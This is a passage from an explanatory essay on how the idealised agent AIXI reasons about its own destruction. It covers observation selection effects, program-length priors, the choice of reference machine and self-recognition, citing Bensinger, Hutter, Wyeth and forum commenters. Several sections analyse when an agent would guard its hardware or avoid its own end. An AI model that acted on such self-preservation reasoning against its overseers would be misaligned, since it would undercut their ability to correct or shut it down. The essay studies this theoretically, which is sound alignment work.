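Every factor is 1 or less, so the odds can never move towards the risky environment. Suppose the true risk of death is 10% a step and AIXI initially assigns the risky environment a thousand times the probability of its safe twin. If AIXI is still running after 66 steps, the odds are about even. If it is still running after 131 steps, they are nearly a thousand to one in favour of the safe twin, even though the risky environment is the real one.

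Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI only sees histories in which it has survived. Out of a thousand robots exposed to this risk, about one would still be running after 66 steps. That robot's history would contain no evidence of what happened to the other 999 unless it had been watching them.

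They also proved that if a computer can calculate the true environment's probabilities, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step falls towards zero over time, however dangerous that environment is. Wyeth's comment mentioned this too. The limit is hardly relevant for a robot under a constant 10% risk, which will almost certainly break long before getting near it, but the robot's confidence may be badly wrong well before then.

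This result applies only on-sequence, meaning along the history the agent actually lives through. AIXI may hold quite different beliefs off-sequence, about what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Martin and colleagues give an example in which the agent can either take a safe action, which always brings the same percept, or jump off a cliff, which kills it. An AIXI that gives this danger enough weight never jumps. The safe action brings the same percept whether or not the cliff is deadly, so even a thousand safe steps don't change how dangerous AIXI believes the cliff to be. In their words, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." To become sure of its immortality, it would have to take deadly risks and survive them.

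With Leike and Hutter's badly chosen reference machines, AIXI's caution persists for the same reason, but there the danger is imaginary.

The robot on the factory floor has never stood under the press, so its survival is no evidence of whether the press is dangerous. The ten wrecks can provide that evidence, but what the robot can learn from them depends on the prior probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses.

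AIXI's history can at least include partial losses. A commenter named itaibn0 imagined it running on several machines in different places, sharing their data. When one machine breaks, AIXI gets only blanks from that place and can no longer act there. After a few such losses, it might predict that losing every machine would leave it with only blank percepts forever. Another commenter, lmm, could not see why AIXI would mind. itaibn0 answered that even an agent that understood its own physical nature should not particularly care about losing its machines if the loss did not make its goals harder to achieve.

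### Missing probability as ignorance

All of these results treat missing probability, or semimeasure loss, as a chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this the mainstream view and question it, although Hutter helped develop it. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death.

A model may stop producing predictions at a different time from when the robot stops working. A program that models a card game might get stuck in an endless calculation about the next hand while the robot still works perfectly. A good simulation of the press might go on producing black images forever after the crash, with no loss.

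On the alternative reading, a program that falls silent has failed to make a prediction. The missing sixth in the lamp example could then belong to the lit lamp, to the dark lamp, or partly to each. The probability of a lit lamp is between 2/3 and 5/6, and AIXI has no basis for choosing a number within that range. Instead of one probability distribution, it has a set of possible ones, called a credal set.

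Wyeth and Hutter examined a pessimistic decision rule for an agent with a credal set, which uses the Choquet integral to value each plan by the worst distribution in the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst way to fill the missing steps is with a reward of 0 forever. Death has the same value, so the pessimistic agent behaves identically to one that expects to die.

With other rewards they can behave differently. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions, 1 and 2, which give rewards of 1 and 2 respectively. Action 1 is safe, but each time the agent chooses action 2, there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on.

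Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. Always choosing action 2 doubles each reward, but the agent's chance of surviving to collect it halves at every step. If the gap means death, this policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

If the gap represents ignorance, the value is higher, as Wyeth and Hutter note. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every missing step, which brings the total to 4/3. Normalisation goes further and removes the gap, so the agent expects to receive 2 every time.

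| What the missing probability means | Always choosing action 1 | Always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Nothing, because of normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Only the agent that interprets the gap as death chooses the safe action. With negative rewards, pessimism has the opposite effect. The robot with rewards between −1 and 0 walked under the press because it valued the ten missing steps at 0 and ten steps at the bench at −4. A pessimist would assign each missing step the worst possible reward, −1, value the press at −10, and stay at the bench.

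Pessimism also has the technical advantage that, under suitable conditions, a computer can approximate the pessimistic value from below. It generally can't do this for the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst, and they suggest looking for a well-founded form of normalisation instead.

Wyeth and Hutter's work on AIXI's embeddedness failures contains some evidence that normalisation helps with learning. They studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with its percepts, and let an adversary pick the actions. Without normalisation, the variant can fail to learn even a world that just returns each action as the next percept, whereas the normalised version eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. But a normalised agent can no longer represent its death as silence,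 and would have to use something like an endless black screen.

The death reading lets designers decide how good or bad each finite history is. V_V wanted an AI to be able to destroy itself, for example by crashing its spaceship into an asteroid to deflect the asteroid from Earth. Under Wyeth and Hutter's general scheme, a designer could give a high value to a history that ends in such a crash. The pessimistic rule cannot reproduce every such choice.

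### Whether the world goes on

The asteroid example depends on what happens to the Earth after the crash, which the agent's history leaves out. Bensinger made a similar point in reply to Cyan, who had said that an AI only needs to know that death would end its learning and acting. Bensinger said that an agent that understood itself as part of the world could have hypotheses about states of the world that do not include it. He thought a Cartesian agent could not represent such states directly, because all its hypotheses concern its own internal states and their possible causes. Even a program that halts seemed to him more like a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI, than a representation of the world without AIXI.

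Cyan disagreed. AIXI's predictions are all about its inputs, but the programs that make those predictions can model entire universes, including times when the agent is gone. Cyan, a practising Bayesian statistician, wondered whether the difference in intuition came from professional habit, since statisticians routinely distinguish their beliefs about how the world works from the predictions about new data that follow from them.

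A program can stop writing output without halting, which supports Cyan here. Such a program could simulate the whole factory, including the robot's hardware, and write camera images for as long as the camera works. After the press came down, it could write no further percepts but continue to simulate, on its internal tapes, the factory without the robot, including the lights, the other machines and the night shift. Bensinger's description fits only a program that stops computing altogether.

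But AIXI cannot use the difference. Both programs predict the same percepts and rewards up to the crash and none afterwards, so no evidence could favour one over the other, and AIXI would give more weight to whichever was shorter. People who expect the world to outlast them may write a will or buy life insurance, but AIXI has no reason to do either, because the rewards it maximizes stop when its percepts do. The more general values that Wyeth and Hutter allow do not help much, since they too depend only on the history of actions and percepts, and a history that ends at the asteroid is the same whether or not the Earth survives.

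The commenter jimrandomh thought it was a mistake to define an agent's goals in terms of its senses. He argued that if the goals were about the agent's model of the world, the agent could find itself in that model and the difficulty would disappear. Houshalter had no idea how anyone would begin to write a program that could find a copy of itself in its model of the universe.

The robot's conclusion about the press does not strictly require any of this, because it concerns only the end of the robot's own perceiving and thinking. A robot could accept it without any view on whether the factory would still be there afterwards. Bensinger wanted more for a practical reason. He told Cyan that people build an AI to improve the rest of the world, not the AI's internal states, so they will probably want its beliefs to resemble pictures of an objective world, in which agents like it "happen to exist,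 sometimes".

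## Whether watching others break makes its own end more probable

AIXI gives some weight to programs in which its percepts stop, so the robot on the factory floor starts with at least a small probability that the press would end its percepts. It has since watched the press crush ten machines of its own make. How much these observations raise that probability depends on which programs they rule out and how long the remaining programs are.

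### Two programs with the same past

In an invented example, two programs simulate the whole factory, including the press, the camera and every machine, one of which is the robot's own. Both have correctly predicted every percept so far, including the pictures of all ten wrecks. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the press crushed the robot's own machine. The first program, Stop, predicts that no more percepts would arrive, while the second, Continue, predicts that they would keep arriving. The example assumes for now that both programs have identified the right machine as the robot's, which is a separate difficulty.

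Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after any history:

$$\frac{P(\text{Stop}\mid\text{history})}{P(\text{Continue}\mid\text{history})}=\frac{2^{-\ell(\text{Stop})}}{2^{-\ell(\text{Continue})}}\times\frac{P(\text{history}\mid\text{Stop})}{P(\text{history}\mid\text{Continue})}$$

Both programs gave every past percept a probability of 1, so the last fraction is 1. Seeing the ten wrecks, or a thousand more, therefore doesn't change the odds, which depend only on the lengths of the two programs. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that silence might represent ignorance instead of death. This doesn't change the odds either, although it could change how the robot responds to them.

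The robot could test the two programs by stepping under the press, but it could observe only one of the two possible results. Continued percepts would refute Stop, but if percepts ended, AIXI would not be there to update. Martin and colleagues described this selection effect.

### What the wrecks rule out

The wrecks do rule out other programs. Before the robot saw the press at work, the simplest program might have been one in which machines never break. Suppose it takes 3 bits to add a rule to this program that crushed machines stop working. Stop needs another 5 bits to end the robot's percepts, and Continue needs another 12 to exempt the robot's machine from the rule.

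| Program | Extra bits | Share before the first wreck | Share after ten wrecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbreakable: all crushed machines keep working | 0 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Stop: crushed machines break, and the robot's percepts would end | 8 | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| Continue: crushed machines break, except the robot's | 15 | 0.003% | 0.8% |

The first wreck eliminates Unbreakable, which raises the robot's probability that the press would end its percepts from 0.4% to 99.2%. The other nine wrecks change nothing. Stop was 128 times as probable as Continue from the start, because it is seven bits shorter and 2^7 = 128.

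If the two bit counts are swapped, so that ending the percepts takes 12 bits and exempting the robot takes 5, the wrecks raise the probability of Stop from 0.003% to 0.8%, leaving Continue at 99.2%. The robot's end is then about 255 times as probable as before, but still under 1%, and more wrecks can't raise it further.

The odds affect what the robot does. Suppose it again has ten steps left at its workbench, worth 6 in total, while Continue predicts a reward of 1 a step under the press. If the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of Stop, stepping under the press has an expected reward of about 0.08, so the robot stays at the bench. If they are 128 to 1 against Stop, the expected reward is about 9.9, so the robot steps under the press. The robot stays at the bench if the probability of Stop is above 40%.

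Watching other machines break matters because it rules out the program that predicts endless percepts without making the robot's own machine an exception. Before the first wreck, that program could treat all machines alike because crushed machines might keep working. Afterward, a program that predicts percepts from a crushed robot has to reconcile that prediction with a rule that crushed machines break.

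### Laws and exceptions

The example assumes that a few wrecks can establish a general law about machines, but they can't under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule of succession. After ten wrecks, the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the next machine will break. But Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that the rule's assumptions give zero probability to the law that every machine the press ever crushes will break. Laplace spread his starting probability evenly over all possible rates of breakage, so any single rate, including exactly 100%, has zero probability. Even if there were just 1,000 machines, the law would have a probability of only 11/1001, or about 1%, after ten wrecks.

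The remedy is to give the law some probability at the start. In Hutter's example, the law gets half and the other rates share the rest, and after ten wrecks the law has a probability of 11/12. The Solomonoff prior similarly gives some probability to every computable law, since each has a program of finite length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses this to show that Solomonoff's method can confirm that all ravens are black, a standard example in philosophy.

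*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) shows that a confirming case can still lower the probability of a law. The philosopher Jean Nicod's criterion holds that a black raven always supports the law that all ravens are black. Suppose the robot has seen nine wrecks and is considering three programs. The first, with a share of 60%, predicts that the press breaks whatever it crushes but will be switched off before the tenth machine. The second, with 10%, predicts that the press will keep running and break everything. The third, with 30%, predicts that the press will break the tenth machine but crush the eleventh without breaking it. The law that the press breaks every machine it crushes holds under the first two programs, so its probability is 70%. When the press breaks the tenth machine, the first program is refuted. The second program then has 10 of the remaining 40 percentage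 points, so the law's probability falls to 25%.

The same paper finds that even when a law is true, belief in it approaches certainty more slowly than any rate a computer could calculate, partly because of programs that place an exception far in the future. "Ten to the power of ten to the power of ten" takes few symbols to write, so a program in which the law fails at the machine with that number is short and keeps its weight for an extremely long time. An exception adds as many bits to a program as are needed to specify its position. Specifying "the machine that carries this camera" may take very few bits, so a program that exempts that machine may also be short.

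### The cost of an ending

Bensinger thinks that carrying on is the simpler hypothesis. He argues that a machine that can output 0, output 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only output 0 or 1, and that nothing in AIXI's experience justifies the extra complication. For example, a program might include an instruction to stop when the press crushes the robot. The program has never carried out that instruction, so no past percept depended on it. Without the instruction, the program would fit the history just as well and use fewer bits.

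Xia objects that a Solomonoff predictor can predict that a sequence will end. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its top predictions should be 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a zero is still a number, whereas an ending would be like "PINEAPPLE" appearing in a sequence that had contained only numbers. Xia answers that the zeros are enough. That seems right as far as behaviour goes, since Martin and colleagues later proved that receiving no more percepts and receiving an endless percept with zero reward have the same value for AIXI.

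Bensinger's next reply is better. Before an agent jumps off a cliff, every run of zeros it has experienced has eventually given way to a 1, and every punishment has stopped. This experience looks nothing like a regular countdown, so the shortest program that reproduces it is unlikely to go on to predict endless zeros.

He also compares a Solomonoff predictor to a person whose toaster burned and cut them this morning in a series of implausible ways. He thinks the predictor would view its own death roughly as that person would view the idea that the universe will cease to exist if they try to make toast again.

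The analogy leaves out evidence from other people's toasters. Someone who knew that the same model had killed ten neighbours would stop using theirs, whatever they believed about the universe. Bensinger could answer that the deaths would be evidence only for someone who already thought of themselves as similar to the neighbours, and that for AIXI they would just be more sensory input.

His argument about length is also weaker than it seems, because AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its history, and a longer program can still have a large share of the weight. Against a single shorter rival, Stop gets a third of the weight if the ending adds one bit to its length, and 3% if it adds five. The deletion argument shows that a shorter rival exists, at least for programs with an instruction to delete, but not how much shorter it is. However, there may be many rivals, because percepts could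 continue in many ways, and their combined weight could make Stop's share smaller.

### The cost of an exception

In the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, Cyan asked why Bensinger was so convinced that the mistaken view would have the shorter program. Cyan expected AIXI to discard most programs with bad physics as it learned how the world works, leaving programs that contain general physical laws. Any remaining program that predicted more percepts after AIXI had smashed its own hardware would need extra code to treat that hardware differently from all other matter. Cyan admitted that this intuition conflicted with the one people get from noticing that a program with a halt instruction is longer than the same program without it.

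Cyan and Bensinger seem to have different kinds of program in mind. In Bensinger's kind, the ending is a separate instruction, and deleting it saves bits. In Cyan's kind, the program uses physics to calculate the state of the camera and copies the camera's signal to the output. When the simulated press flattens the simulated camera, there is no signal left to copy. Nobody can shorten this program by deleting the ending, because the ending follows from the same physics that predicted the ten wrecks. A programmer would have to add code that invents pictures to keep them coming.

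If the shortest program that fits the robot's history is of Cyan's kind, Bensinger is wrong to say that a simpler rival always exists. Neither of them measured the programs' lengths in bits. The length of the shortest program for a given output is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no computer can calculate it in general. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but there is no general way to confirm that it has found the shortest.

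### The machine that supplies the percepts

The commenter itaibn0 found a weakness in Cyan's argument. Any program that AIXI gives weight to must already single out the part of the universe that matches AIXI's percepts and actions. AIXI considers a simulated factory only because some machine in it has a camera that shows what AIXI sees.

Suppose that 9 of the exemption's 12 bits pick out the robot's machine from 512 in the factory, and the other 3 protect it from the press. Stop also has to pick out the robot's machine, since it takes its percepts from there. If both programs already contain those 9 bits, the exemption adds only 3 bits, while the ending adds 5. The odds then change from 128 to 1 in favour of Stop to 4 to 1 against it. Stop's share is then 20%, which is too low to keep the robot at its workbench.

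Cyan replied that these were two different ways of being special. AIXI can learn that its percepts come from a certain machine, which agrees with physics, but the claim that the machine is exempt from physics is false. The distinction is sound, but being false does not make a program longer. Until the press comes down on the robot, no percept contradicts a program that includes the exemption, and only the program's length counts against it. Cyan would still need to show that, once a program has identified the machine, protecting the machine takes more code than ending its percepts.

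### Reading from the wreckage

A program that simulates the factory also needs a procedure for turning the factory's state into percepts. The procedure might read part of the robot's memory and output the values as the next image and reward. The program's predictions after a crash depend on how the procedure locates that memory.

Suppose the program reads from a fixed position or from particular atoms. Both still exist after the press has come down, so the program keeps reading and outputs whatever is in the crushed silicon. By default, it therefore predicts a stream of meaningless images and rewards. Predicting silence or a pleasant afterlife would each require extra code.

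Alternatively, the procedure might search the factory for something that works as the robot's memory. After the crash nothing does, so the program may search forever without producing another percept. This outcome is silence, and it needs no extra bits either. The 5 bits for an ending and the 12 for an exemption are therefore only illustrations. The real numbers depend on details of the program that no past percept has tested.

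The commenter matheist proposed that several AIXItls share their data. In this scenario, someone drops an anvil on one of the machines, and the others plug into it and read a garbage sequence of observations and rewards. According to matheist, each then reasons that if it is computed in the same way as the broken machine, it should avoid anvils.

The robot would learn more from data of this kind than from pictures of wrecks. A program that predicts the data needs a procedure for reading a crushed machine's memory. Using the same procedure for the robot's own memory would probably take less code than adding a different one, so Cyan's argument about exceptions applies to the robot's percepts as well as its hardware.

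But garbage will not necessarily keep the robot away from the press, because the program also reads the rewards from the wreckage. If the crushed memory reads as zeros, the robot expects no more reward, and the press is as bad as death. If it reads as random values between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5, or 5 over ten steps. A robot that gets 0.6 a step at its bench would stay there, but one that gets 0.4 would choose the press. If the damaged memory is stuck at its highest value, the robot expects the maximum reward at every step and would choose the press over any bench that gives less.

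### Physicalists and their imitators

Bensinger's argument about length extends to every drastic change in the agent's hardware. Xia points out that AIXI's class includes every computable reasoner, so it should include physicalists, reasoners that treat their own thinking as a physical process. If physicalists predict better, Xia argues, AIXI will eventually use the predictions of one of them. A large enough AIXItl would contain a copy of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl.

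Bensinger replies that containing such a reasoner is not enough. A system that ran every possible program and never updated on evidence would contain a copy of him too, but it would make no use of that copy. A physicalist program can influence AIXI only if it predicts AIXI's percepts better than its rivals do. He claims that for every physicalist program in the class, there are simpler programs that match it on everything that has happened so far but then make predictions no physicalist would make, and that these simpler programs would outweigh it.

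There are two ways to build an imitator. One is to run the physicalist and override its prediction about the press, which makes the program longer. The other is to remove the parts of the physicalist that were not needed to predict past percepts, which makes it shorter. An agent that has spent its whole life in a quiet laboratory has never needed a theory of damaged circuits, so much can be removed, and Bensinger's claim is plausible.

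An agent with more varied experience is a harder case for him. Xia suggests that engineers could let AIXI learn about its hardware through a series of barely safe modifications. For example, they might stick a magnet to one of its fuses and let it notice that its right arm slows down. Suppose they run twenty tests, each with eight possible effects. A program without a theory of the hardware has to list the results at 3 bits each, or 60 bits in total. A physicalist program might need 25 bits for a theory that predicts all twenty. It would then be 35 bits shorter and outweigh the list by about 34 billion to one.

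This partly answers Bensinger's question to Xia about how anyone could provide sensory data that only the physicalist can predict by simple means. However, the tests don't refute an imitator that abandons the theory of the hardware only for total destruction. Bensinger compares this to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction lets it escape to a better place. No safe test can decide the matter, because the robot survives all of them. Whether this imitator is simpler than the physicalist depends on whether it takes more code to apply the theory to total destruction or to suspend it there. This is the same question that Bensinger and Cyan dispute.

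### What the convergence theorem covers

Xia says that in the limit AIXI always wins against programs, and a well-known theorem about Solomonoff's method lies behind this confidence. If a program of K bits generates the percepts without any randomness, the theorem gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(e_t\mid e_1\ldots e_{t-1})\bigr)\;\le\;K\ln 2$$

Here ξ is the probability that the weighted mixture of all programs assigned to the percept that arrived at step t, so each term measures the error at that step. The formula omits the agent's actions, which AIXI knows. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, if K is 100, the errors add up to no more than 69.3, even if the robot runs forever. AIXI can therefore assign a probability below one half to the percept that arrives at most 138 times. Hutter gives a similar bound for worlds that involve chance.

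The sum has one term for each percept that arrives, so if the press ends the robot's percepts after step 1,000, the sum has no term for step 1,001. Stop and Continue both predicted the first thousand steps without error, so AIXI could give Continue 99.9% of the weight without bringing the sum any closer to its limit.

Hutter also assumes that the true source never stops producing percepts, although he lets the predictor consider sources that do. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a world in which the robot dies. When Martin and colleagues needed the bound for a risky environment, they applied it to that environment's safe counterpart instead.

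If garbage arrived after the crash, the theorem could apply, but it would not protect the robot, because it limits the total error and not when the errors occur. A completely wrong prediction about the press adds only 1 to a total that may reach 69. A person could similarly predict the weather correctly every day for fifty years and still make one fatal mistake about whether a wire was live.

The theorem also holds only on-sequence, so it gives no assurance about the press while the robot stays at its bench.

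### The choice of reference machine

The lengths of Stop and Continue depend on the reference machine. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any output by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. Hutter considers 100 bits a reasonable size for such a constant, and says that perhaps even 2^30 bits, about a billion, would be reasonable.

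Evidence usually makes such constants unimportant. An observation is worth one bit when one program assigned it twice the probability that its rival did, so a hundred such observations offset a hundred-bit handicap. But Stop and Continue assign the same probability to every wreck, so observing wrecks favors neither. The machine's initial preference therefore remains, and a lead of seven bits is small enough for a change of machine to reverse it.

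*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes an imaginary danger that persists because AIXI never tests it. While AIXI keeps to one fixed policy, the environment that would punish any departure makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of programs, so its share never falls. If AIXI is to keep to the policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the reference machine behind this bad prior needs about ten extra bits to run any program for an ordinary machine. A rule that only allowed machines that can imitate an ordinary one with few extra bits would therefore not exclude it.

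Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" raises a version of this problem, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* includes among the puzzles for any theory of induction. Something is grue if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Before that date, every green emerald fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The second law sounds contrived in English, but in a language with a basic word for grue and none for green, the first would take longer to state. Similarly, a reference machine could have a single short instruction meaning "breakable, unless it is the machine that supplies the percepts", and on that machine Continue might well be shorter than Stop.

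Most people would call such a machine unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of probabilities over all machines that he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter considered requiring short translators to and from some standard machine, but observed that choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

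Whichever reference machine a designer chooses, a wreck refutes the programs that predicted the wrecked machine would survive, and no number of wrecks refutes either Stop or Continue. But the choice can determine whether, after the first wreck, the robot is almost sure that the press would end its percepts or almost sure that it would not. A designer who wanted a cautious robot could pick a reference machine on which Stop is the shorter program. The robot would then avoid the press, but the designer would have had to know beforehand what the robot was supposed to learn from the wrecks.

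## Whether the agent can recognise itself among the machines it watches

When we compared Stop with Continue, we assumed that both programs identified the robot's own machine on the factory floor. People take the corresponding step when they count themselves among those who die. The step is less obvious for AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs that turn actions into percepts, and none of them contains anything like the word "I".

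According to Bensinger, AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every indexical hypothesis (one about where in the world it is). Some of its programs simulate physicalists, but none represents AIXI itself as "me", the agent doing the hypothesising.

### Camera, arm and processor

AIXI can still settle some questions about its location. Suppose the factory has 512 machines, and AIXI considers 512 programs that share the same physics and differ only in which machine's camera supplies the percepts. AIXI can then test whether its percepts come from machine 7. If someone covers machine 7's camera and the picture stays bright, AIXI discards the program for machine 7.

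AIXI can find its arm in a similar way. Suppose a mirror on the ceiling shows all 512 machines, each of which raises its left or right arm at every step. AIXI commands its own machine, and the others choose at random. After each step, AIXI discards every program in which its commands control a machine that raised the other arm. This rules out about half of the remaining wrong machines. Of the original 511, about one is left after nine steps, and after twenty the chance that any is left is about 1 in 2,000.

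AIXI can learn which camera it sees through and which arm it moves without learning that the processor between them does its thinking. In AIXI's formula, future choices come from the "max" operations, which lie outside every program. A program that connects AIXI's commands to machine 7's arm may also simulate machine 7's processor in detail, but the simulated processor doesn't produce those commands, because the program reads them from its input tape.

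An anonymous commenter on Bensinger's dialogue suspected that AIXI lacked a symbol for "me". Another, cousin_it, answered that it doesn't need one, since any sufficiently powerful programming language can express self-reference. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source code. But a quine in AIXI's hypothesis class refers to itself and not to AIXI, which is outside the class. The anonymous commenter replied that a program can refer to itself without being a learner that can find itself in a universe it is modelling.

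### A twin under the anvil

Bensinger claimed that two physically identical AIXI-type agents could never fully understand each other. In reply, matheist proposed giving the agents cameras and mirrors, letting them wiggle their limbs, and lighting up a smiley face on each one whenever it received a reward, then putting them in a room together.

In a later version of this proposal, AIXItls learn to avoid anvils by reading garbage from a crushed machine. matheist thinks one of them might take years to work out that it is computed the same way as the similar machines across the room.

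In reply, cromulented argued that the survivor's own inputs continue, so the twin's destruction is just another percept. That is true, but the experience of a person at a funeral also continues, and anyone who learns from the deaths of others does so as a survivor. What the survivor learns depends on which programs the evidence favours, and here it favours programs that read both machines' memories with one procedure.

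Suppose that procedure takes 40 bits and pointing to a machine takes 9. A program that uses one procedure for both machines needs 58 bits, and a program with two separate procedures needs 98. If the shared procedure outputs garbage for the crushed twin, it also predicts garbage for the survivor's own percepts if the survivor is crushed, unless the program uses extra bits to exempt the survivor.

In a second exchange between the two commenters, matheist said that many people believe their minds are separate from their bodies, yet generalise from other people without much trouble. cromulented answered that AIXI is structurally unable to reject this separation, whereas humans may be able to.

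Suppose that, instead of an anvil flattening the twin, a falling bolt damages only its processor. Its camera and limbs still work, but it walks in circles and ignores rewards. The survivor can model the damaged processor and correctly predict that the twin will walk in circles. When it considers a bolt through its own processor, however, most of its programs still take commands from the input tape, and the formula assumes those commands will be the best available. The exceptions are programs like V_V's, which hand all later actions to a simulated agent, but they need extra code for a handover the survivor has never experienced.

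*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Such an agent can treat facts about a similar agent as evidence about itself, and vice versa. The paper proves that the Solomonoff prior favours this, because describing two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing two different ones. AIXI's programs can also be shorter when they describe two similar bodies, but they don't describe AIXI's policy, so they can't link it to the twin's policy.

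### One agent on ten machines

itaibn0 imagined linked machines that all belong to one agent, so the agent doesn't need to compare itself with others. Suppose there are ten, each in a different city with its own camera and arm. After nine accidents have each blanked one camera and stopped one arm, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/11 that the tenth machine's camera and arm will fail too.

The agent's prior is also less of an obstacle here than on the factory floor. There, a program had to single out the robot's machine as the source of the percepts, so exempting that machine from the press might have added little to the program's length. Here, the program singles out all ten machines for the same reason. To exempt only the tenth, it must also identify that machine, which takes about three bits, and then state the exemption. The phrase "the last one left" might identify it just as briefly,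 so the agent should lean toward the right prediction but not be certain of it.

lmm doubted that the agent would mind such losses. The agent could come to expect blank input from a city, but lmm did not see how it would conclude from this that its goals were less likely to be fulfilled.

Whether AIXI can recognise itself among the machines depends on the reward. If each of ten machines adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, the total falls from 1 to 0.9 when the first breaks, then to 0.8, and reaches 0.1 after nine have broken. AIXI needs no concept of death to predict that losing the last machine will reduce the total to 0, and it will guard that machine.

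Suppose instead that a supervisor gives the agent a reward of 0.6 per step whatever happens to the machines. The agent has seen the reward continue after all nine losses, so by the same extrapolation it expects the reward to continue after the tenth, when there will be no agent left to receive it. It has learned from the nine losses what happens to its senses and limbs, but its thinking continued each time because the remaining machines took over the work.

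lmm also thought that AIXI could not treat a machine it runs on differently from a helpful ally. itaibn0 answered that an ally behaves in ways that benefit the agent, whereas the actions of its own machines match its output signal and give it much finer control. If an ally always told it the truth and did exactly what it asked, itaibn0 saw no reason to treat that ally differently from a part of itself. On this view, the agent needs to know what its machines do for it, and the label "me" adds nothing.

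That works until somebody cuts the cables, a case itaibn0 deliberately set aside. Separating five machines from the other five leaves each group with five blank pictures, just as if the missing machines had been destroyed. But all ten machines are still running, now as two agents making separate choices. An agent that had learned only from accidents would expect the missing arms to hang still, and might be surprised to see one of them working.

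### A computer that always agrees

In dankane's thought experiment, AIXI comes across a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI suspects that BRAIN's outputs are the ones that actually affect the world. To test this, it makes a trivial change to BRAIN that alters one unimportant output. It doesn't drop an anvil on BRAIN, because that would be very bad for AIXI if the suspicion were correct.

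Bensinger called the scenario reasonable but said that AIXI would treat BRAIN as it treats a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI could study and improve BRAIN, but it would never expect a change to BRAIN to destroy AIXI's own inputs, outputs or working memory. dankane replied that AIXI would have enough reason to be careful even without that expectation, because if it believes that it can act on the world only through BRAIN, it will expect to lose all influence over its percepts when BRAIN is gone.

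One possible answer, from Bensinger's dialogue, is that AIXI might expect to go on affecting the world by some other route, and even to lift heavier objects telepathically once its clumsy body was out of the way. But a robot whose arm motor has failed has already observed that its commands to that arm did nothing, and a program that predicts telepathy must also account for the absence of that power then. Dankane therefore has the better argument about control of the arm.

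The trivial alteration to BRAIN is harder to learn from in a real machine, where BRAIN is the computer that makes AIXI's choices. Suppose AIXI would have chosen "left", but the alteration makes the arm go right. If the alteration affects the wire to the arm, AIXI's record contains "left" while the camera shows the arm going right, and AIXI can learn from this mismatch that the wire matters. If the alteration affects the choice itself, the record contains "right", which matches what the camera shows, so AIXI learns nothing about where its choices come from.

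This leaves AIXI vulnerable to changes that impair its choices. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.6 a step at its bench and has ten steps left. An engineer offers it an extra 0.1 a step to accept a slower processor. AIXI's formula assumes that it will still make the best choice at every later step, so it expects a total of 7 instead of 6 and accepts. If the robot then finds the right action only half the time and earns only the extra 0.1 otherwise, it averages 0.4 a step, or 4 in total.

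Earlier experience with slow processors wouldn't necessarily help. The history would contain the poor choices, but AIXI treats recorded actions as inputs and doesn't have to explain why it chose them. Its formula still takes the maximum over possible actions at every future step, however many bad choices it has made.

### Learning from one's own hand

Wyeth discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and summarised Hutter's view in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, though he warned that he could not speak for Hutter. Hutter thinks the problem will not matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, just as a person writing on paper can read the words and see their own hand holding the pen. AIXI's programs do not have to predict the action bits, but they must predict what the camera shows after each action, and the shortest program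 that does this will include a model of the agent's hardware.

Wyeth added that this model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the action bits. The gap in dankane's test concerns the same hardware. An agent can learn from its camera that fire melts its fingers, that its arm needs current and that a scratched lens blurs the picture. It can also open its own casing, find the processor and learn what the chip is made of. But the camera gives it no reason to expect that damage to the chip would make its choices worse.

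Hutter has also argued that people got along fine for most of history while believing in a soul. This is a fair point about everyday dangers, because an anvil that smashes a robot's processor will usually smash other parts too, and a robot that wants to keep its camera and arms has a reason to avoid it. The argument is less reassuring about a robot that can modify itself. People who believed in souls could not open their own heads and swap the parts, but engineers could easily give a robot the means to do so.

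### Existential despair

So far, a better model of its own hardware has only helped the agent, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) that a very good model could ruin it. He considered it a mild failure if an approximation of AIXI took itself apart for spare parts or failed to recognise itself in a mirror. He thought the agent was more likely to come to doubt that its decisions had any effect on reality, and then behave erratically.

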